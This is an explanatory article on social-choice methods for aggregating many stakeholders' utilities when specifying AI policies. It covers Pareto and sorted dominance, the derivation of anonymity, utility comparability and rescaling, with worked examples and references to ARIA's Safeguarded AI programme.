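# Anonymous aggregation: sorted utilities, Lorenz dominance and ordered weighted averages in AI safety specifications

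## Choosing one AI policy for very many people

Anonymous aggregation is a way of comparing options that affect many people. The comparison is based on how well the worst-off person fares under each option, then the next worst-off, and so on up to the best-off, regardless of who is in which position. The idea comes from welfare economics, where economists use it to compare distributions of income and well-being. It matters to AI safety because one AI system can affect millions of people, and whoever sets its rules has to decide what is acceptable for all of them together.

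A policy, here, is a rule for how an AI system acts in every situation it may meet. A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests ought to count in choosing the policy. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everyone an AI system affects, which is often the general public. Suppose an AI system controls a national electricity grid. Under one policy, it responds to a shortage by cutting off the countryside first. Under another, it rotates blackouts through every district, and under a third, it keeps large reserves and raises everyone's bills. The grid can run on only one of these policies, and each leaves some people worse off than they would have been under another.

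### Guaranteed safe AI

An explicit choice is most clearly needed when engineers want to prove something about the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that aim for a quantitative guarantee of safety instead of a record of passed tests. Such a guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including the uncertainty about those effects. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against the specification, within the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit, such as a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the weather, and the specification could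 be a ranked set of driving rules. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification, so even a flawless proof will certify a system that does terrible things if the specification permits them.

Some specifications cause hardly any dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also arrange specifications on a scale of ambition. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties sit near the middle, and at the top is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. More ambitious specifications have to settle more conflicts between people. For example, a rule for who loses electricity first will face opposition in every district it names.

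"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. But deliberation can end in disagreement, and the verifier still needs a definite specification to check the system against.

One response is to give every stakeholder a veto. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies this case. It starts from a menu of candidate deployments and a set of stakeholders who can only accept or reject what they are offered, each with a different tolerance for risk. The task is to find a choice that all of them accept, or to certify that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Randomizing can help, because a mixture that routes 90% of traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback may meet everyone's threshold.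 But if nothing is acceptable to everyone, which seems likely with millions of stakeholders, the developer still has the original problem, since switching the system off is also a policy and also leaves some people worse off. And if several choices do pass, unanimity gives no reason to prefer one of them.

One way to choose a single AI policy for people who disagree is to use a rule that combines their interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" but notes that institutions cope with such disagreement, for instance by voting. The previous edition (2025) was more specific about method and suggested combining social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, with techniques for pursuing several objectives at once.

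An AI policy favours some stakeholders over others even if nobody chooses an explicit rule for combining their preferences. Bachmann and colleagues observe that preferences are usually combined implicitly, or not at all, while a small number of people make the consequential design choices. Nobody can then inspect the reasoning. An explicit rule is at least open to criticism, but it can also make an unjust decision look technically sound. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* warns of "pluralism washing", in which technical work on disagreement distracts from questions of power. A rule that ignores identity also cannot give some groups more weight than others, though Bachmann and colleagues add that some groups may deserve it at some stages of development.

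### A British call for bargaining solutions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set out to build a working version of guaranteed safe AI with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that monitors other AI agents and checks their actions against a formal world model and specification. The call for proposals for the programme's social strand, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), appeared on 15 October 2024 and offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months.

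ARIA listed "quantitative bargaining solutions" among its open problems. In economics, a bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one feasible outcome when the parties want different things. ARIA wanted such rules for differences in goals, risk tolerances and preferences that discussion would not reconcile, and it gave two examples of what a team might build. The first was a method for combining "reach-avoid" specifications, which require a system to reach certain states and avoid others, into a single score for each course of events. The second was a way to explore the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off. ARIA suggested doing this with offline multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded data to serve several goals. The program would then have to converge, within a reasonable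 number of iterations, on the policy that the bargaining solution selects.

That second example works only if the frontier is small enough to explore or the rule is strong enough to pick from a large one. With many stakeholders, the frontier is too large to explore, so the choice depends almost entirely on the rule.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for this strand lists the projects of the six funded teams, which range from AI that follows the law to ways of verifying safety without exposing private information. The project closest to the bargaining question is "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach" (ASPAI), led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. It aims to find methods for eliciting and combining stakeholders' views on acceptable risk thresholds and safety conditions, for use in a gatekeeper.

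The programme around these teams then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that each new frontier model over the preceding year had exceeded his expectations. ARIA had planned a dedicated machine-learning team, but he now expected many of the abilities it was meant to develop to arrive without it, and ARIA stopped selecting the team. By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a new thesis. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper now seemed less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight projects sharing £22 million.

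After the change, Ammann still names bargaining solutions for combining people's preferences as a concern, including when information about their attitudes to risk is incomplete, although the call for that strand has closed and the programme ends in late 2027. She also gives a reason to think that the question of how to combine preferences becomes more pressing as AI improves. When machines can search for proofs at great scale, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people must still examine with care.

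### Why efficiency rules out so little

A natural first requirement for any rule is that it should never select a policy when another on the menu would make someone better off and no one worse off. If the stakeholders are numbered from 1 to n, a policy's utility vector is the list of n numbers that measure how well each of them fares under it. A policy with vector u Pareto-dominates a policy with vector w if u is at least as high as w in every entry and higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto efficient, or undominated, if no other policy on the menu Pareto-dominates it.

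This demand is hard to object to. It also needs very little information, because it only requires comparing each stakeholder's utility under one policy with the same stakeholder's utility under another. Nobody has to decide whether a gain to one person outweighs a loss to someone else. But when there are many stakeholders, one policy seldom dominates another.

If all the utilities under two policies are independent draws from one continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero, and the first policy is better for any given stakeholder with probability 1/2. It is better for all n stakeholders with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because only the order of each stakeholder's two draws counts.

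With 20 stakeholders, the chance that one policy dominates another, 2⁻ⁿ, is 1 in 1,048,576. A given policy among 1,000 has 999 rivals. The chance that at least one of them dominates it is at most the sum of the 999 separate chances (the union bound), which is 999/1,048,576, or about 0.00095. The policy is therefore undominated with probability above 99.9%.

The union bound is crude for smaller numbers of stakeholders, but an exact calculation exists. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, restate a known recurrence that has a simple reading. Rank the policies by what they give the last stakeholder. Only the policies ranked above a given policy can dominate it, so it survives if it is undominated in that smaller group as far as the remaining stakeholders are concerned. Its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, so averaging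 over the ranks gives the answer for n stakeholders from the answers for n − 1. For a menu of 1,000 policies the recurrence yields these figures:

| Stakeholders | Chance that one given policy dominates another | Expected number of undominated policies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 29 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 157 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 401 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 765 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 999 |

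Efficiency therefore narrows the menu sharply for two people, but for twenty it removes only about one policy in a thousand. Lengthening the menu hardly helps. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) shows that dominated policies disappear when the number of stakeholders reaches about twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies. That is 20 stakeholders for 1,000 policies and only 40 for a million. With 1,000 stakeholders, a menu would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ policies, a number with 151 digits, before dominated ones began to appear.

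In real cases, utilities may be coarse, with many people indifferent between many policies. Jacobovic and Zuk show that coarseness delays this effect but doesn't prevent it. For a single policy among 1,000, the change from probably dominated to probably undominated comes at around 7 stakeholders when utilities are continuous. When utilities take only two equally likely values, it comes at around 20, counting a policy with an identical utility vector as dominating.

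Correlation between people's interests matters more. A grid policy that causes frequent nationwide blackouts, for example, is bad for almost everyone. If 1,000 stakeholders fell into five blocs, with identical interests inside each bloc and independent ones between blocs, they would behave like five stakeholders. The expected number of undominated policies would then be 157 out of 1,000, instead of nearly all of them. If everyone agreed perfectly, only one policy would be undominated. The figures in the table are therefore a benchmark, not a forecast for any actual menu of policies. Conflicting interests have the opposite effect and leave more policies undominated. When policies only divide a fixed total among people, no division can dominate a different one, however few people there are.

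Efficiency is still a sensible minimum, but someone choosing among hundreds of undominated policies needs a comparison that ranks more pairs of them. One candidate is sorted dominance, which arranges each policy's utility vector from lowest to highest and then applies the Pareto test.

### Three people and four policies

A small example is enough to follow each step by hand. Three people face four policies, with these utilities:

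| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Person 1 would choose A, while persons 2 and 3 would both choose B. C treats all three alike and is nobody's favourite.

None of the four policies Pareto-dominates another. A dominating policy must have a larger total, so A, C and D, which each add up to 15, cannot dominate one another or B, which adds up to 17. B does not dominate any of them either, because person 1 gets 2 under B and at least 5 under every other policy. All four policies are therefore efficient, and the Pareto test cannot narrow the choice.

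Comparing positions instead of people will reduce the four candidates to three. Counting transfers from better-off to worse-off people as improvements will reduce them to two, and attaching definite weights to the positions will leave one. Each step requires an assumption that Pareto dominance does not need.

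## From equal treatment to sorted utility vectors

Sorted dominance compares the worst-off person under one policy with the worst-off person under another, even when they are different people. This is legitimate only if it doesn't matter who occupies which position. The usual formal version of equal treatment is too weak to guarantee that. This is easy to miss, partly because social choice theorists use "anonymity" for two different properties.

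### Two properties called anonymity

Suppose persons 1 and 2 exchange their utilities under every policy in the running example. A then gives (1, 9, 5), B gives (6, 2, 9), C still gives (5, 5, 5) and D gives (4, 8, 3). A decision rule has rule anonymity if such an exchange, made under every policy, never changes its ranking of the policies. The mathematician Kenneth May used a version of this property in 1952 to prove that simple majority voting is the only rule for deciding between two options that always produces a result, treats voters alike, treats options alike and breaks a tie in favour of a side when a single voter moves towards it.

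Rule anonymity is a modest requirement that excludes dictators but, as Bachmann and colleagues note, allows an AI system that ignores everybody's input. It also doesn't give everyone the same influence. In an example from *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025), two voters have high stakes in a proposed reform and a third has very low stakes. The rule depends only on the set of reported stakes, not on who reported them. Even so, a high-stakes voter's report can move the probability of reform from 0 to one half, while the third voter's report leaves it at one quarter.

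Outcome anonymity means that rearranging the utilities under a single policy, while leaving the rest of the table unchanged, doesn't affect how good that policy is. For example, a policy giving (9, 1, 5) and a policy giving (1, 9, 5) are equally good. This property permits sorting, because a sorted vector is a rearrangement of the original.

Pareto dominance has rule anonymity but lacks outcome anonymity. Relabelling everyone consistently leaves every Pareto comparison unchanged. But Pareto dominance cannot rank (9, 1, 5) against (1, 9, 5), since person 1 does better under the first and person 2 under the second. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, make a similar point about infinite populations. They reserve the name "Anonymity" for outcome anonymity and call the weaker property "Permutation Invariance".

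Even a rule that ranks every pair of policies can have rule anonymity without outcome anonymity. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that divides each person's cost by the range of costs that person could face, then adds up the results. Option X costs two people (2, 4), option Y costs them (4, 2), and lower is better. If a third option Z costs (3, 3), both ranges are 2, and X and Y tie with a score of 3. If Z costs (1, 8) instead, the ranges become 3 and 6, so X scores 4/3 and Y scores 5/3. X now wins, although X and Y are rearrangements of each other and neither has changed. The rule still has rule anonymity, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Outcome anonymity fails because the third option affects how X and Y compare.

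### Deriving outcome anonymity

The argument from rule anonymity to outcome anonymity assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ranking of two policies depends only on information about those two. It also assumes Pareto indifference, under which two policies are equally good if every person is as well off under one as under the other. Finally, it assumes that the rule can handle any table of utilities for three or more policies, and that its ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that any two policies are either ranked in order or tied.

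The proof goes back to d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Let u stand for (9, 1, 5) and v for (1, 9, 5), which differ by a swap between persons 1 and 2. Policy P gives u, policy Q gives v, and suppose that the rule ranks P above Q. A third policy, R, serves as a stepping stone through three hypothetical tables:

| Table | P gives | Q gives | R gives | What follows |
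|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | v | v | P is above Q, and Q ties with R, so P is above R |
| 2 | u | u | v | P is above R, and P ties with Q, so Q is above R |
| 3 | v | u | v | Q is above R, and R ties with P, so Q is above P |

The first comparison in each row carries over from the previous situation by independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the utilities of the two policies being compared have not changed. The tie in each row follows from Pareto indifference. In Table 3, Q has the utilities that P had before and wins as P did, so the names of the policies make no difference.

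If we exchange persons 1 and 2 throughout the starting table, P gives v and Q gives u, as in Table 3. By rule anonymity, P must still rank above Q. But Q ranks above P in Table 3, and by independence the rule must rank P and Q the same way in any two tables that agree about them. The rule therefore cannot have ranked P above Q. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that it cannot have ranked Q above P. Since the ranking is complete, P and Q must tie. Any rearrangement of a longer vector is a series of such swaps, so by transitivity all its rearrangements tie.

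Similar reasoning for arbitrary pairs of vectors shows, more generally, that a single ranking of utility vectors determines every decision the rule makes, so no fact about the policies matters except their utilities. This is welfarism. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* credits the result to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to the economist Amartya Sen, who published his version in the same year, and notes its prominence in later surveys such as *Social Choice with Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1984). Hall and colleagues now recommend a version of welfarism to engineers who design automated power grids and transport systems. If small errors in measured costs must not overturn a ranking, one continuous function of the individual costs represents the entire ranking.

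Welfarism alone does not imply outcome anonymity. *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) points out that a rule that adds up utilities but counts person 1 twice is welfarist. Rule anonymity excludes such a rule.

### Where a critic should attack

Pareto indifference is the best premise to challenge, because it makes everything except utility irrelevant. Suppose each person would be exactly as well off under one plan for rationing electricity as under another. Under the first plan, officials choose which districts to cut off by lottery. Under the second, they choose the districts that voted against them. Pareto indifference implies that the plans are equally good. A critic who thinks the second plan is worse, even though no one's utility differs, rejects Pareto indifference and can therefore resist the conclusion.

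Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference with the philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that if one alternative is better than another, it must be better for at least one person. Without that principle, they argue, a society could make "empty gestures" that benefit nobody and may do harm. But they say the defence needs a comprehensive account of well-being that includes liberty, autonomy and good relationships as well as pleasure and income. On such an account, people whom officials have targeted for their votes may well be worse off, so the two plans would no longer have the same utility vector.

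This defence is reasonable in theory, but an AI developer will rarely have utilities of that quality. They are more likely to come from surveys or from a reward model, a program trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and may not capture the difference between a lottery and a reprisal at all. If they don't, Pareto indifference makes the two morally equal only because the measurements missed the difference, and the critic's case is much stronger.

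The standard rule anonymity axiom swaps people's utilities but leaves their other characteristics in place, so an opponent can object that person 1 works hard and deserves extra weight. Blackorby and colleagues therefore use a weaker axiom, which swaps the characteristics too. It allows a rule to reward hard work, as long as anyone else with the same record would receive the same reward. They show that even this axiom, combined with the other premises, leads to outcome anonymity, provided that every person could have had any of the characteristics. The final rule therefore cannot give extra weight for hard work, again largely because of Pareto indifference. Hall and colleagues are more cautious about anonymity in general, which they consider natural when all agents have equal standing but possibly inappropriate when some have a priority level fixed in advance.

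If we give up independence of irrelevant alternatives and use the range-based rule, a developer could reverse the ranking of two serious proposals by adding a third that nobody intends to deploy. A critic could instead object to the hypothetical tables, arguing that a rule only has to handle situations that can actually arise. This objection has some force. Blackorby and colleagues construct a case with only two possible patterns of background facts, in which a rule satisfies Pareto indifference and independence but maximizes total utility under one pattern and favours the worse-off under the other. However, a developer who has to commit to a rule before measuring anyone's utilities needs one that works for many possible tables.

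The last step of the proof depends on completeness, which is easy to overlook. Without it, P and Q might be neither ranked nor tied. Someone who believes that certain conflicts between people have no correct answer can accept every other premise and leave (9, 1, 5) and (1, 9, 5) unranked. This position is consistent, and Pareto dominance is an example of it. Its drawback is that, with many stakeholders, it may remove few options from the menu.

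### Sorted dominance

Sorting a utility vector x with n entries puts them in order from the lowest, x(1), to the highest, x(n). We say x sorted-dominates y if x(k) is at least y(k) in every position k and strictly greater in at least one. The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed a comparison of this kind for two people in 1966. Sen extended it to any number of people in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and economists now call it the Suppes-Sen relation.

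Outcome anonymity, Pareto dominance and transitivity together imply sorted dominance. By outcome anonymity, the utility vectors x and y are each as good as their own sorted versions. If sorted x Pareto-dominates sorted y, then sorted x is better, so by transitivity x is better than y. This argument assumes that a utility of 5 means the same for everyone. When utilities can't be compared between people, *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) treats the usual anonymity axiom as too strong and replaces it with a weaker one.

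The running example looks like this after sorting:

| Policy | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 8 |

B is better than A in the bottom and middle positions and equal at the top, so A is eliminated, leaving B, C and D. No other pair is comparable. C has the highest minimum but the lowest maximum, so it neither dominates another policy nor is dominated by one. D is higher than B at the bottom but lower in the other two positions.

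Rearranging B's utilities also shows that B sorted-dominates A. If person 1 gets 9, person 2 gets 2 and person 3 gets 6, the result, (9, 2, 6), Pareto-dominates A's (9, 1, 5). In general, x sorted-dominates y exactly when some permutation of x Pareto-dominates y.

For one direction of the proof, suppose that x sorted-dominates y. We rank people from worst-off to best-off under y and give the person in position k the utility x(k). That person had y(k) before, so everyone now has at least as much as before, and somebody has strictly more. The new vector is a permutation of x that Pareto-dominates y.

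For the converse, suppose that some permutation x′ of x Pareto-dominates y. Take the k people who are worst off under x′. Each has at most x′(k) under x′, and no more under y than under x′. So at least k people have at most x′(k) under y, which means that y(k) ≤ x′(k). Since x and x′ have the same sorted version, x′(k) = x(k), and so y(k) ≤ x(k) for every k. At least one of these inequalities is strict, because x′ has a larger total than y and sorting leaves totals unchanged.

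The result also removes the need to search through permutations. Twenty people's utilities have about 2.4 billion billion of them, but sorting two lists of twenty numbers is enough to answer the question.

Sorted dominance can also be understood as agreement between welfare functions, which turn a utility vector into a single score. *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies* (Foster, Majumdar and Mitra, 1990) describes Pareto dominance as the comparisons on which all welfare functions agree, provided the functions rise whenever one person's utility rises. If the functions must also ignore who gets what, the comparisons on which they all agree are those of sorted dominance. If x sorted-dominates y, every such function gives x the higher score. If x is lower than y in some sorted position k, at least one such function gives y the higher score, for example the utility in position k plus a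 small enough fraction of the total.

The functions that agree in this way can differ sharply on everything else. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that adding up utilities and leximin both satisfy independence, rule anonymity and a strong Pareto condition. Leximin compares the worst-off first and moves up a position only to break a tie. In the running example, the sum selects B and leximin selects C, but both rank B above A.

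### The impartial observer

If B replaces A, person 1's utility falls from 9 to 2, so defenders of sorted dominance need a reason to call the change an improvement. In the best-known argument, people judge policies without knowing who they will be.

The economist John Harsanyi, in papers published in 1953 and 1955, imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming each of the people affected. This observer has a one-in-three chance each of 9, 1 and 5 under A, and of 2, 6 and 9 under B. Swapping two people's utilities doesn't change these chances, so the observer is indifferent to permutations. The observer is certain to get at least 2 under B but has only a two-in-three chance of it under A. The chance of at least 6 is two in three under B and one in three under A, and the chance of 9 is one in three under both. B offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, so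 the observer would choose B whether very cautious or very reckless. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and it coincides with sorted dominance when everyone's position is equally likely.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they have no basis for estimating their chances of being any particular person. Rawls argued that they would concentrate on the worst-off position, though he measured positions by goods such as income and opportunity, not by utility. Applied to utilities, his reasoning favours C, where nobody has less than 5. Harsanyi's observer maximizes expected utility and so prefers B, with its average of 5⅔. Both approaches rank B above A.

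The main objection is that choosing a policy for several people differs from accepting a gamble for oneself. A gambler who loses at least had a chance of winning, but person 1 never had a chance of being person 3, and the gains of persons 2 and 3 don't make up for person 1's loss. Rawls similarly accused utilitarianism of neglecting the distinction between persons. The thought experiment is also somewhat circular. The observer doesn't care who gets which utility because the set-up has removed any reason to care, so anyone who doubts outcome anonymity has grounds to doubt the set-up too.

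The observer is therefore more useful as a test of one's own convictions than as a proof. The objection is weaker, though, against sorted dominance than against adding up utilities. Adding up utilities can rank a policy higher even if it makes the worst-off person worse off, as long as others gain enough. Sorted dominance rules this out, because whoever is worst off under B has more than whoever is worst off under A.

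### Infinitely many stakeholders

Economists often treat future generations as an endless series, but with infinitely many people, outcome anonymity contradicts Pareto dominance. Suppose people are numbered with all the integers, negative ones included, and everyone numbered 1 or higher has a utility of 1 while everyone else has 0. If each person then takes the utility of the next person up, the utilities are only rearranged, so by outcome anonymity the two situations are equally good. But person 0 has gone from 0 to 1 and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto dominance the new situation is better. Goodman and Lederman respond by keeping only rule anonymity and giving up completeness. They cite a proof by the philosopher Amanda Askell that no complete ranking in this setting satisfies both rule anonymity and Pareto dominance.

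Outcome anonymity can be partly preserved. Fatalini and Serafin (2026) explain in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* that permutations that move only finitely many people cause no conflict. Some that move infinitely many are also harmless, provided that repeating the permutation eventually returns each person to their starting place, which never happens in the shift above. Complete rankings that respect Pareto dominance and ignore permutations of finitely many people exist, but proving this requires some form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) instead weaken the Pareto condition, so that a change must count as better only if nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain. A numerical welfare function can then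 ignore every permutation, provided that no subset of the possible utility levels is ordered like the integers, without end in either direction. A rating scale from 1 to 10 meets this condition, but the real numbers do not.

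## What utilities must mean before they can be sorted

Sorting policy A's utilities put person 2, whose utility is 1, below person 3, whose utility is 5. This order is meaningful only if both utilities are on a common scale. Pareto dominance needs no such scale because it compares each person's utility only with that same person's utility under another policy. Sorted dominance requires interpersonal comparisons of utility, which economists and philosophers have long distrusted.

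### Harmless and harmful rescalings

We can often replace a person's utilities with different numbers that carry the same information, just as we can convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Comparing two people's utilities, like comparing two temperatures, requires a common scale. A sound method of ranking policies must give the same result after any replacement that preserves the information, so a list of these replacements specifies exactly how much we know about people's utilities.

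Sen distinguished the main cases in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, and the economist Kevin Roberts treated them systematically in 1980. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, describe such requirements as filters on the information that a rule may use. Four cases matter here. In the table, u is a person's utility, f is any increasing function, and b is a positive number:

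| What we assume | Harmless replacements for u | What we can then ask | What we can then use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparability | f(u), with a different f for each person | Does this person prefer x to y? | Pareto dominance |
| Level comparability | f(u), with the same f for everyone | Is this person better off than that one? | Sorted dominance, leximin |
| Unit comparability | a + bu, with the same b for everyone but a different a for each person | Is this person's gain larger than that person's loss? | The sum of utilities |
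| Level and unit comparability | a + bu, with the same a and b for everyone | Both of the previous questions | Lorenz dominance, ordered weighted averages |

Lorenz dominance compares running totals of the sorted utilities, and ordered weighted averages multiply each sorted utility by a weight and add the results. Because both add up the utilities of different people, they need units as well as levels to be comparable between people. An ordered weighted average needs only comparable levels if all the weight is on the worst-off position, and only comparable units if every position has the same weight.

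Suppose we square all twelve utilities in the running example, which is harmless if only levels are comparable. B still sorted-dominates A, and every other pair remains incomparable under sorted dominance. But C's running totals change from (5, 10, 15) to (25, 50, 75), and D's change from (3, 7, 15) to (9, 25, 89). C no longer Lorenz-dominates D, because D now has the larger total.

Now suppose that only units are comparable, and add 10 to person 1's utility under every policy. All four totals rise by 10, so B still has the largest sum. But the sorted vectors of A and B become (1, 5, 19) and (6, 9, 12), so B no longer sorted-dominates A. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) showed more generally that a complete ranking must rank policies by the sum of utilities if it satisfies independence, rule anonymity and a strong Pareto condition, and ignores where each person's zero lies. An anonymous rule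 that meets the other conditions and favours the worse-off therefore has to compare levels.

### Multiplying one person's utilities by ten

If neither levels nor units are comparable, we can multiply person 2's utilities by ten and leave everyone else's alone:

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sorted | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 5 | 5, 9, 10 | 5, 14, 24 |
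| B | 2 | 60 | 9 | 2, 9, 60 | 2, 11, 71 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 5 | 5, 5, 50 | 5, 10, 60 |
| D | 8 | 40 | 3 | 3, 8, 40 | 3, 11, 51 |

No policy now Lorenz-dominates another. It follows that no policy sorted-dominates another, because a policy that is at least as high in every sorted position also has running totals at least as high. All four candidates therefore remain under both criteria, whereas before, sorted dominance left three and Lorenz dominance left two. The Pareto comparisons have not changed. Leximin previously selected C and now selects A, the one policy that sorted dominance had eliminated.

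We can't tell from Person 2's behaviour which table is right. Person 2 ranks the policies in the same order in both tables and would accept the same gambles between them, because multiplying every utility by ten multiplies every expected utility by ten. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no satisfactory rule for social choice can work from individual rankings alone. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if we also know people's attitudes to gambles. To avoid it, we need to be able to compare utilities between people.

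AI developers face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their behavior. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling a person's reward function doesn't change their best policy, so observing their behavior can't reveal the scale. But doubling one person's rewards can change which policy maximizes the sum across people.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

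The best-known remedy rescales each person's utilities so that their worst policy gets 0 and their best gets 1. A policy with utility u gets (u − min)/(max − min), where min and max are that person's lowest and highest utilities. In 1999, the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic argument for adding up utilities scaled this way, a rule called relative utilitarianism. They had to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing an option leave the ranking of the others unchanged. Their version requires this only if everyone considers the removed option equivalent to some lottery over the rest.

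This scaling undoes the multiplication by ten, but it doesn't restore the original result. B was person 1's worst policy, with a utility of 2, and D was person 3's worst, with a utility of 3, so both utilities become 0. D's lowest utility is no longer higher than B's, and B now sorted-dominates D.

The method assumes that the distance between worst and best matters equally for everyone, which is badly wrong when somebody has little to lose. For example, three households might face two plans for rationing electricity. Plan Q slightly raises the bills of the first two households. Plan P avoids this but repeatedly cuts power to the third, where someone depends on a dialysis machine. On a scale that all three accept, P gives (51, 51, 5) and Q gives (50, 50, 50), so Q Lorenz-dominates P. Scaling each household's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 gives (1, 1, 0) for P and (0, 0, 1) for Q. P now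 sorted-dominates Q, because two small savings count for more than one person's dialysis.

Suppose we add a third plan, a permanent blackout that gives everyone 0. The ranges become 51, 51 and 50, so P gives (1, 1, 0.1), Q gives about (0.98, 0.98, 1), and Q Lorenz-dominates P again. Under the range-based rule that Hall and colleagues describe, adding a plan can also change how two others compare.

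The method gives everybody a similar amount of influence, much as elections give one vote each to people who care a great deal and people who hardly care. That is a reasonable principle for sharing power, but with this method the lowest utility in the sorted vector no longer belongs to the person who fares worst.

### Variance, quantiles and agreed measures

Another method subtracts each person's average utility and divides by the standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance across the menu. Extreme policies have less influence than under 0-to-1 scaling, but the result now depends on how many similar policies are on the menu. In the running example, listing B twice changes all three standard deviations but none of the ranges. This method assumes that everyone has equally much at stake in a typical choice from the menu, which would still understate what the dialysis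 patient can lose.

Alamdari and colleagues use only each person's ranking of policies. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities, and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. A policy's quantile for a given person is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better than this one.

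Some policy always reaches a quantile of at least 1/e for everyone at once, meaning that each person likes it at least as much as about 37% of all policies, measured by volume. One such policy is the centre of mass of the solid formed by all policies' state-action frequencies. Each person's expected reward is linear in those frequencies, so a flat cut through the centre separates the policies that the person likes more than the central one from those they like less. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, each side of any such cut contains at least 1/e of the volume, which gives the guarantee. No higher guarantee is possible in general. When there is only one state, there are as many actions as people, and each person cares only about a different action, the best guarantee falls towards 1/e as the number of people grows.

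The centre of mass doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues search for the highest quantile that everyone can reach together, which amounts to sorting the quantiles and maximizing the lowest. They tested this method in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Five agents each care about a different warehouse, and their penalties for incidents differ in scale. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. Maximizing the sum of rewards gave 0.44, leximin 0.29, and the quantile method 0.02.

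These figures make the quantile method look better than it is, because the index used returns that the experimenters had already scaled from 0 to 1. If one agent's penalties are larger because incidents really hurt that agent more, a rule should take the difference into account. Quantiles also depend on how we count policies and, like 0-to-1 scaling, leave out how much the dialysis patient has at stake.

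For the running example, a policy's quantile can be the share of the four policies that a person likes no better. The methods then leave different menus:

| Utilities used | Policies left by sorted dominance |
|---|---|
| Original | B, C, D |
| Person 2's multiplied by ten | A, B, C, D |
| Scaled from 0 to 1 | B, C |
| Equal variance | B, C, D |
| Quantiles | B, C |

Instead of felt utility, a developer can also sort an agreed measure, such as each person's probability of injury. A chance of one in a million is the same number for everyone, so levels and units are both comparable. The difficulty is that the developer must then assume that equal probabilities are equally bad for everyone, including people who would recover slowly, and that effects outside the measure don't count.

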